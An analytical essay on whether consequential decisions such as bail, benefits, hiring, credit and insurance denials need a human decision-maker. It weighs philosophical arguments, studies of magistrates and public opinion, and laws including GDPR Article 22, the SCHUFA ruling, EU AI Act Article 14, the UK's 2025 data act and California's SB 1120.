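A jury fits this ideal well, since any juror could one day be a defendant. Many other officials don't fit it. Immigration officers who order deportations are usually citizens, whom their own country can't deport, and a wealthy judge who hears eviction cases is unlikely ever to face eviction. If the first premise requires a real prospect of changing places, much of what human officials do now fails to meet it. If it requires only that the official live under the same legal system, the benefit to the person facing deportation is unclear.

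Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want their argument to hold even if a program sentences as well as a judge. The value of being able to change places must therefore lie in the relationship between judge and defendant, in which neither stands permanently above the other. If the value were that judges who can imagine a prison cell sentence more carefully, researchers could compare sentences and find out whether a program is equally careful. The argument is most persuasive for criminal punishment, where judge and defendant live under the same prohibitions, and much less so when an office allocates daycare places.

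### Someone who can see an exception

Suppose a welfare office stops the benefits of anyone who misses an appointment, and a claimant misses hers because she was getting a neighbour out of a burning flat. Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, argues that human discretion serves individual justice, which means deciding each case on its own merits. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule that is right for most cases will be unjust in some that its makers didn't foresee.
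2. A program can weigh only the kinds of facts that its design and training prepared it to weigh.
3. Therefore somebody who can recognise an unforeseen fact must have the power to act on it.

The second premise is true of a risk score with nine inputs but much less certain for a language model, which can read the claimant's letter about the fire and explain why the fire might excuse her. The model may do this unreliably, but that is an objection to its competence and might not apply to the next model. Huq adds that human officials often generalise too, and that some laws deliberately allow no exceptions. For example, a driver who breaks a fixed speed limit can't escape liability by showing that the road was empty.

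Huq also considers the hope for mercy, and replies that nobody has a right to it. That is true, but a person may still have a claim to be heard by someone who can grant mercy.

He takes the worry about generalisation more seriously for findings of guilt. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it was blue at noon. A friend who walked past at noon and saw blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would probably have seen red if the screen had been red. Statistics about a group are like the owner's evidence, since they stay the same whether or not this particular person committed the crime. Punishing people on such evidence gives them little reason to behave well. This objection does not apply to predictions, such as those in bail cases. It also concerns the kind of evidence used, which a human judge could misuse as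 easily as a program could.

### Bail judges as simple rules

The case for individual justice assumes that human judges look for exceptions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far simple rules could reproduce the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In more than 22,000 cases from 2020 to 2025, the magistrates chose between a personal bond, which releases a defendant without upfront payment, and a bond that requires money.

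For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, here about facts such as the defendant's age, charges and earlier warrants. They set aside the cases that none of a magistrate's trees predicted correctly, about 18 per cent of the total. They then fitted a new tree, at most five questions deep, to each magistrate's remaining cases. The new tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

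The 85 per cent figure is less impressive because the hardest cases were removed first. For a magistrate with the average share of cases removed, it amounts to about 70 per cent of the original total. Always predicting "no personal bond" would have been right in 82.5 per cent of the original cases, though it would have missed every release. The decision trees did more than predict the most common outcome. One that matched 92 per cent of a magistrate's remaining decisions scored 93 per cent when releases and refusals were weighted equally.

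A predictable magistrate may still listen to every defendant and usually hear nothing unusual. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of the cases they had set aside and found clerical errors, charges from other counties, and details missing from the data. In two cases both recorded as assault on a family member, the magistrate gave a personal bond to a man accused of slamming a car door on a woman's ankle but refused one to a man accused of punching his wife repeatedly and hitting their three-month-old child. This is the kind of individual attention Binns has in mind. The researchers don't report how many of the 100 cases were like these two and how many were clerical errors, so 18 per cent is a poor estimate of how often magistrates make exceptions.

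The disagreements between magistrates are harder to defend. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. The trees for two of the magistrates gave different answers for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or under. Cases that look alike in the data may differ in severity, which could explain some of this, but probably not why two magistrates treated young people so differently. They seem to apply different rules about age, which would make a defendant's freedom depend partly on which magistrate is on duty.

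Giving judges more discretion can make their decisions less consistent. Huq notes that differences between judges grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places, after the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. Manchanda and colleagues think people will always need a human to turn to when the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual. That is a narrower role than deciding every case, but they don't conclude that programs should replace magistrates.

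### Power that has to explain itself

Lazar's own argument concerns what rulers owe to everyone they govern, including people whose cases never come up:

1. Governing power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen can find out whether its holders have the right to it and keep within its limits.
2. Citizens can find this out only if the holders can explain how they decide.
3. Officials who rely on secret or inscrutable programs often can't explain how they decide.
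4. Therefore their use of such programs is often illegitimate.

To support the first premise, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The town did appoint this person, but nobody can verify it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives the passer-by any reason to obey.

Lazar thinks officials can often satisfy citizens' claim to an explanation by explaining the system as a whole, including its rules, its data, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised each part of it. This doesn't require a human to decide each case. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had received benefits. The problem came to light when people discovered that the system averaged recipients' incomes under a rule it should never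 have applied. A human clerk's decisions would have been no more legitimate if the clerk had applied the same rule without explaining it.

Some critics think that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a mysterious treatment over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because trials can show whether a treatment works, and patients have reason to trust doctors, whose interests mostly match theirs. Bail predictions are harder to check, though the estimates by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang weaken that part of the reply. A defendant also has less reason to trust the state than a patient has to trust a doctor.

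Other critics, including Huq, point out that human minds are opaque too, and that a defendant with no legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm. Lazar answers, convincingly, that an institution can explain which procedure it followed and what evidence it used without knowing what went on in the judge's head. But a well-documented program could meet the same standard, so this answer supports requiring an explanation but doesn't show that the judge must be human.

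John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, values having a judge who can take responsibility for a decision and answer for it to the person it affects. An accurate printout of a program's reasons doesn't provide this, and critics of autonomous weapons raise much the same concern. One objection is that government ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never saw. That is enough if the affected person wants a mistake corrected and the minister has the power to correct it, but not if she wants to face whoever judged her.

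### Systems that citizens can't take part in

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worries about government by algorithms even when their results are excellent. He adapts an older argument against rule by experts:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can take part in making them and can understand them.
2. The more a government relies on complex algorithms, the less citizens can do either.
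3. Therefore reliance on such algorithms threatens legitimacy, even if it improves decisions.

The second premise is doubtful for courts, because ordinary citizens take little part in bail hearings now. They can, however, influence the law that judges apply. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) argues that algorithms could increase this influence by making trade-offs visible. In the bail simulation described earlier, a program could have substantially reduced either crime or jailing, depending on how its users set it. Legislators could debate and vote on that setting. With human judges, the balance between crime and jailing results from thousands of separate decisions without anyone choosing it.

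The benefit depends on who chooses. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly points out that a system can turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone makes a final decision. An official who approves the result at the end is too late to question those choices.

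Winter also fears that moving judicial power to advanced AI would endanger the independence of the courts. A government that wants to jail its opponents has to win over or replace many human judges, but if AI decided the cases, it might need to alter only one program. This may be the best political reason to keep human judges, and it doesn't depend on their being wiser than machines. The protection comes from having many judges, though, so a small agency whose staff all take orders from one director gets little of it.

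### Judging the judgement

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) argues for judging a program by its output. He proposes a contest in which evaluators compare opinions written by a program with those of human judges. If the program's opinions are at least as persuasive, he thinks people should be willing to accept it as a judge, regardless of how it works internally.

Persuasiveness is an imperfect guide, because a program could learn to write convincing opinions for bad decisions. The reasons in the opinion may also differ from what produced the decision, although people sometimes suspect the same of human judges. A more basic difficulty is that writing good opinions doesn't give anyone the authority to decide cases. A law professor may write a better opinion than the judge did, but the losing party doesn't have to obey it. A legislature could use Volokh's contest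 to identify programs worth appointing, but it would still have to appoint them.

Huq offers the most developed alternative to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* still describes his analysis as the most systematic, despite the changes in AI since 2020. He starts with the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. The case naturally suggests that everyone should have access to such an official.

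Huq thinks the story is misleading because it leaves out the people whom human review would wrongly help. He calls these imaginary claimants Elizabeth Taylors. They appeal without a good case, and some of them win. Money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. An essay in the online magazine Psyche imagines wealthy parents objecting to low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers raise enough of these grades, the appeals add more errors than they remove. Mistaken reversals also harm other people, such as the needy family who would otherwise have had the home.

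Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual performance standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. Auditors would test the whole system and improve it for everyone, so that correcting mistakes wouldn't depend on who complains. Huq answers the objection that this abandons Catherine Taylor by arguing that a mistake alone doesn't prove she was wronged, since criminal courts also accept some risk of convicting the innocent.

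But criminal courts also let the convicted appeal. An audit is good at finding errors that follow a pattern, such as underrating applicants from one district. It may miss a false record in one woman's file, because a single record hardly changes the averages, and she is the person best placed to notice it. So the strong case for audits is not a reason to drop appeals. Appeals don't have to go to a human, however. If a second program corrected false records more reliably than officials did, Taylor would have reason to prefer it.

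Huq also suggests that a machine can protect an applicant's dignity, because she doesn't have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger. In the surveys by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, benefit claimants, who might seem to have the most to gain from this, were slightly less willing than others to let an AI decide. That finding doesn't support Huq's suggestion, but it doesn't refute it either, since people can misjudge what would be good for them.

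His proposal is less radical than its title suggests. He excludes decisions with too little data or nothing measurable to predict. He also excludes decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what courts do. He bases these limits on what machines could do in 2020, not on any right of the person judged. If machines become good at moral reasoning, his argument will support leaving more decisions to them.

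### Raz's test

Raz judges an authority's legitimacy by whether obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have. A driver has reason not to hit anyone at a crossing. She does better by obeying the traffic light than by guessing what other drivers will do, so she should obey it without deciding at each red light whether to stop. It makes no difference that the light is a machine. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), Raz can plausibly be read as giving all authority the same basic structure, whether it belongs to a parent, a government or an expert. If so, it is hard to see why he would exclude a reliable program on principle.

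Raz also held that a binding directive must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of how people ought to act. This condition may exclude a program that calculates a score, because the program may have no view. A legislature could perhaps meet the condition by adopting the program's outputs as its own, as a city does with its traffic lights. The legislature would then hold the authority, with the program as its instrument.

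The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz's test itself. Someone might manage her savings better by obeying a brilliant investor, but that doesn't give the investor a right to command her. Lazar likewise denies that competence is enough, and says that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. The objection is stronger for the decisions in dispute here. A traffic light directs drivers, but a defendant refused bail stays in jail whether or not he follows any directive. Helping people act on their own reasons can't be the whole justification for locking them up. Raz's test therefore justifies guidance by machines more easily than coercion by them.

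### Where the human has to be

These arguments call for humans in different places. The table shows how far three arrangements would satisfy each of them, supposing that a machine makes the initial decision:

| Reason for wanting a human | Nominal reviewer | Humans only make the rules | Human hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance | Largely | Unclear | Partly |
| Role reversal | In name only | Partly, if the rules bind their makers | Yes, for those who appeal |
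| Individual justice | No | No | Yes, for those who appeal |
| Explanation to citizens | No | Yes, if the system is open | Partly |
| Participation | No | Yes, if citizens have a say in the rules | Hardly |

A human who reviews decisions in name only satisfies little except the wish for reassurance. The reviewer could in theory face the same kind of judgement as the defendant, but this matters little if the reviewer never judges. Brennan-Marquez would presumably agree, since he also co-wrote the paper that called such arrangements "skeuomorphic humanity". Nominal review can still greatly increase perceived legitimacy, even though it adds the least to normative legitimacy.

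Explanation and participation mostly concern the rules, so citizens could have both even if a program decided every case, provided they could inspect the program and vote on its aims. Individual justice requires a person who can depart from the rules. Allowing an appeal to a human is usually enough to provide this, and it reserves human time for disputed cases.

*The right to human decision*, a paper on AI ethics guidelines, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to keep machines out of some decisions entirely. Individual justice supports the right to contest. Only role reversal and Tasioulas's demand for a judge who answers for the decision in person clearly support keeping machines out, mainly where the state punishes. Opting out is a compromise for people who care about those values when others don't. It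 works well when a less accurate decision would harm the person who opted out, as it usually would a patient, but less well in bail, where a mistaken release may harm somebody else.

An appeal doesn't help someone who can't use it in time. A defendant in Harris County who can't pay for a bond waits in jail, and on a minor charge he may have served most of any likely sentence before an appeal is heard. A human decision-maker who can recognize an exception is therefore useful to him only at the first hearing.

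## Laws that require a human decision

Lawmakers reserved decisions for people long before machine learning was common. A 1978 French law, for example, barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Later laws differ on whether a human must make each decision, supervise the program or hear complaints afterwards, and on how much work that person must do.

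### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Such decisions normally include refusing a loan or a job application, but not choosing which advertisement somebody sees. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

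The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records.

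Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. Laux (2023) explains in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that most AI advises people who formally decide, so a program that recommends which students to admit falls outside Article 22 if an employee makes the final decision. If approving the program's recommendations without examining them counts as human involvement, an organisation can avoid the ban by hiring someone to do that.

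European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in 2017. Under their guidance, oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but some have reasoned similarly. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had used automated decisions to shut drivers out of its app, because its staff played little more than a symbolic part in the process.

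### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank would have to give an explanation it couldn't provide,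 and the agency that could provide it would have no duty to do so.

After SCHUFA, a bank employee's signature does not settle whether a human made the decision. But the court did not define "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not show how much the bank relied on the scores. A bank that refuses 95 per cent of low scorers may be following the score, or its staff may be reaching the same conclusion from the rest of the file. Cases where the score and the rest of the file support different decisions would be better evidence. The judgment concerned credit scores, and in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) treat it as an open question when other rankings and recommendations legally count as decisions.

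### Overseeing the system

Baum and Laux separate two roles that lawyers and engineers often confuse. Suppose an employer's program drafts rejection letters. If no letter goes out until a recruiter clicks "approve", she is a "human in the loop". If the letters go out at five o'clock unless she stops them, she is a "human on the loop". A recruiter whose approval is required is still in the loop even if she pays no attention to what she approves.

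Article 22 of the GDPR is usually read as requiring a person to approve each decision it covers before the decision takes effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people be able to intervene, without having to approve each decision. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and courts, though the Act excludes military systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

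The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it considers a second check disproportionate. The requirement might have helped the man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match, but a police case like his could be exempt.

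Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer may protect people better than someone who approves every decision without thinking. Evidence on reviewers' accuracy partly supports this, since overriding individual decisions often adds errors. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed telling overseers not to interfere where this would increase risks or worsen performance. The final article omits that instruction. It protects the power to override but doesn't address when overriding does harm.

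Article 14 is further from what people say they want. In several experiments, people gave much more credit to a human who decided with a machine's advice than to one who supervised a machine's decisions. An employer could therefore oversee its software as the Act requires, and applicants could still deny that it has the right to decide that way.

It is also unclear what "effectively" requires. Laux complained that the draft Act called for competent overseers without specifying their qualifications, and the final article still sets no threshold. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, but according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it concerned quality management.

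### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The EU had planned to apply it to hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit, welfare and courts | From 2 December 2027 |
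| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

A private employer that installs hiring software in 2026 may therefore never have to comply, as long as the software's design stays much the same. Because software changes often, this exemption may not protect many employers for long, but it gives them a reason to buy early.

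Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force, though the European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council settled its negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own.

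### Britain's change of default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine if they tell the people affected about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene on request. The Act keeps something close to the old ban for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

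The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

For ordinary data, then, Britain now requires human involvement after a decision rather than before it. The American job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment would probably see this as a loss, since they valued a human decision-maker well above a right of appeal. Reviewing decisions only after a complaint saves human time, but which decisions get reviewed then depends on who complains, as Huq pointed out.

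### American insurers and their doctors

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so states write rules for particular decisions. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not a program, may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. A program may still approve care, so the law requires a human only for decisions against the patient.

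SB 1120 covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's defence that its batch refusal program wasn't AI wouldn't help. Signing refusals at 1.2 seconds each could hardly count as considering a patient's history, although the law sets no minimum time. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

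Other states have different rules. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, reports that a Washington law passed in 2026 requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit. The program can therefore decide on a refusal before the physician sees the case. A Texas law of 2025 prohibits the use of algorithms in denying benefits, which would keep the program's output from the doctor. This makes rubber-stamping harder, but it also removes the chance that the program would catch a doctor's mistaken refusal.

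Laws outside health care are often worded more loosely. Virginia requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, and Kentucky makes human review of public agencies' algorithmic decisions depend on the risk. Khan warns that a cursory review can become a way to avoid the law's requirements. Several newer bills try to prevent this by giving workers an explicit right to reject the machine's output or by requiring them to gather their own evidence.

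### China's courts

The Supreme People's Court of China said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not replace judges, however advanced it becomes. Courts may use AI output only for reference, and judges must make the rulings and remain responsible for them. Judges may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. Huq's proposed limits on machine decisions could loosen as machines improve, but the Chinese ban on replacing judges would still apply.

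The opinion guides the courts but doesn't give defendants a right to human intervention like the one in the GDPR. It also encourages software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. A judge who expects a warning, and perhaps a conversation with a superior, may hesitate to depart from the usual result even when the law fully allows it.

### A recruiter with thirty seconds per file

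Suppose a program marks every job application "interview" or "reject", and no letter goes out until a recruiter clicks to confirm. If she clears 300 applications in two and a half hours, she has an average of 30 seconds for each. The law may still treat the rejections as fully automated, even though she confirmed each one.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examines the conditions a reviewer needs. It disclaims any legal interpretation but goes further than the regulators' 2017 guidance. It rejects the assumption that human supervision means a decision isn't automated, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a program's recommendations to treat the program as if it operated alone. Its examples are mostly notorious failures, so they show how oversight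 fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

**Authority.** The recruiter can change any result. But if overriding a result requires a four-minute written justification and agreeing requires none, each override uses the time allotted for eight files. In Poland, job-centre advisers could override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The option to override shouldn't satisfy the test if time pressure or managers keep people from using it.

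**Competence.** A reviewer may judge applicants well and still not know that the program treats a career break as a lack of experience. The EDPS describes judges and police officers in the Basque Country who used a program to assess the risk of domestic violence, often without enough training to interpret its scores. An on-screen explanation doesn't fully replace training, because a simple and plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation.

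A human decision-maker who sees only a score and the program's summary can't notice anything the program left out. She needs the application itself, and preferably a way to ask the applicant about it.

A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute can read 120 words in thirty seconds. She would need two and a half minutes to read a 600-word application, or twelve and a half hours to read 300 applications of that length. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that the time needed depends on the judgement involved, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver broke the law. Thirty seconds is enough to confirm that an applicant for a nursing job has no nursing licence, but not to judge whether ten years' experience makes up for a missing qualification.

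The EDPS adds that reviewers must want to protect the people affected, a condition the legal tests mostly leave out. Staff handling Australia's Robodebt notices could have stopped wrongful ones, but management set targets that rewarded them for issuing more. A recruiter with a quota of three hundred files has a similar reason not to look closely, however much she cares about applicants.

Under the GDPR, the rejections for a missing licence would probably count as human decisions, but those that needed real judgement probably wouldn't, and the employer would need one of the exceptions for them. Consent is doubtful, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse to give it. Under the regulators' guidance, automated sifting may be necessary for a contract when tens of thousands apply, but the case is much weaker with three hundred applications. If the employer bought its scores from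 an outside company, SCHUFA suggests that the company may be making automated decisions too.

In Britain, the employer could lawfully let the program reject people by itself, as long as it used no sensitive data and provided the required safeguards. Applicants would then have a right to human intervention. They lose that right if the recruiter's clicking persuades everyone that a human decided, so nominal review may leave them with less human attention than no review would.

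Once Article 14 applies, the recruiter's click will be neither required by the article nor enough to comply with it. The employer might do better to have a second person, with the power to suspend the program, study the pattern of rejections each week. Baum and Laux recommend separating these roles where possible, because someone who takes part in a process is badly placed to oversee it.

A Californian insurer's doctor who spent thirty seconds on a file would take 25 times as long as Cigna's doctors did, but could still read only 120 words about the patient. A court would have to decide whether that counts as considering a medical history. The best evidence would be the insurer's own logs, which record how long each file stayed open and how often the doctor disagreed with the program. Patients and job applicants rarely see such records. The GDPR helps somewhat by requiring organisations to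 demonstrate that they comply, but usually nobody asks them to until a regulator or an applicant suspects a problem.

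## Whether the demand slows delegation to more capable AI

Laws such as California's, which lets only clinicians refuse care on medical grounds, limit automation however accurate programs become. Public demand can also slow automation without a law, if customers avoid fully automated services or organisations fear a scandal. When a program makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, these delays lead to avoidable mistakes, and to more of them as AI improves.

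### What patients say and what they do

The polls that Pain News Network covered were conducted for Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026). They found that the share of people open to AI in their own care fell from 52 to 42 per cent in two years. The second poll, in January 2026, had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the fall is probably not due to chance. The share who thought AI could make health care more efficient also fell, from 64 to 55 per cent. Ravi Tripathi, who oversees health informatics at the centre, sees this as the usual disappointment after hype and expects openness to recover within two to five years. Pew's finding that young adults are growing more pessimistic gives some reason to doubt him.

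Many people use AI for their health without involving a doctor. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 14 per cent said its advice had led them to skip a doctor's visit.

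Raynes and Maese estimate that this amounts to 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because 14 per cent of a quarter of America's roughly 270 million adults is about 9 million. Ohio State's figure of 51 per cent for important health decisions made with AI and no professional suggests much wider use. The two polls took place within weeks of each other and can't both be right, but even the lower figure means that millions of people have not seen a doctor when they otherwise would have.

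Some of them had little choice. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 per cent had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 per cent in households earning $180,000 or more. Customers' reluctance will therefore probably slow automation most where a human is affordable and available. Defendants and benefit claimants can't switch to another provider, so they can slow automation only by influencing politicians and officials.

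### Laws and the fear of scandal

Legislators have both tightened and loosened rules on automated decisions. Britain loosened its rules in 2025. Laws that restrict automation often require a human somewhere in the process, which delays decisions only by the time that person spends on them.

Public anger has stopped several projects. In 2017 Toronto announced a "smart city" district with a sister company of Google and abandoned it after three years of opposition. Britain's education ministry dropped an algorithm that set pupils' exam grades during the pandemic. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after officials using a biased algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

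These cases show that automation can be politically dangerous, but they are weak evidence of a demand for human decision-makers. Toronto's residents worried about surveillance, among other things, and the Dutch families would also have objected to false accusations from an official. Flint's return to human judgement about its water pipes is better evidence, because the tool it gave up was more accurate than that judgement. Still, a minister who remembers the Dutch case may avoid automation without asking what people objected to.

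Fear of how others will react can also make individual employees rely less on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension, which depended on an evaluator's feedback. They followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, and they did the job worse as a result. They may have done this to look skilled, though, rather than because they believed a human should decide.

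### The jobs people would give to a better machine

If people object to AI mainly because they think it performs badly, their resistance should fade as it improves. Friis and Riley (2025) tested this in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They asked 2,357 American adults about ten occupations each, drawn at random from a list of 940. Respondents first said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist the workers or take over their core tasks, then answered again imagining an AI that outperformed humans at a much lower cost.

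Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, give the details of how Friis and Riley classified the occupations. A majority supported automating 30 per cent of them with current AI, and 58 per cent with the better and cheaper AI. To find out which jobs people reserve for humans on principle, Friis and Riley used seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers into a score for moral repugnance from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as morally off-limits if the whole confidence interval around its average was above 4, the midpoint. About 12 per cent of occupations met that standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from both ends of the scale:

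| Occupation | Moral repugnance |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Family and marriage therapists | 5.64 |
| Administrative law judges and similar officials | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance. That is probably right for file clerks, but counting only the 12 per cent of occupations that were clearly off-limits understates the remaining resistance. Forty-two per cent of occupations lacked majority support for automation even when AI was better and cheaper, so at least 30 per cent were neither clearly off-limits nor clearly open to it. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, too few to reliably distinguish 45 per cent support from 55.

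The rise from 30 to 58 per cent may be exaggerated too. The same people answered both questions, which could have prompted them to raise their second rating. They were also required to assume the AI was better, whereas Bansak and Paulson's respondents seem to have doubted the performance figures they saw. So in practice, people may keep resisting delegation for some time after AI outperforms humans.

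The high score for administrative law judges matters most here because they make the kind of decision this demand usually concerns, such as whether somebody qualifies for a disability benefit. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White workers and women, so if public resistance slows automation, it will protect these workers more than others.

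### Whether learning about AI changes people's minds

An experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether people's views of AI in government change as they learn about it or come under its authority. The researchers recruited American workers through Mechanical Turk and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned their next task. Some got the better-paid task they wanted and others didn't. Whatever their assignment, everyone read eight comments by experts and judged their tone. The comments were mostly about AI's benefits, mostly about its risks, or about fashion.

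Several days later, about 1,500 of the workers answered what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who had read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building. Those who had read about AI's risks were 8 points less likely than the fashion group to support it. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading about the benefits.

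The comments had little effect on views about parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was already lowest. Together with the high repugnance score for administrative law judges, this suggests that the demand for a human is firmest where an official judges an individual. Opinions may also have hardened since 2023, when only 15 per cent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT.

Being assigned a task by an algorithm made no detectable difference to workers' views on AI in government, although it made them less satisfied and reduced the effort they put into the work. This result does not support the idea that people will accept automated government simply by getting used to automated bosses, though a single assignment is a brief experience.

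### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how far doctors can withdraw from prescribing. Its legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, calls the legal lines between medical roles "kind of sacred" but says redrawing such lines is his department's core expertise.

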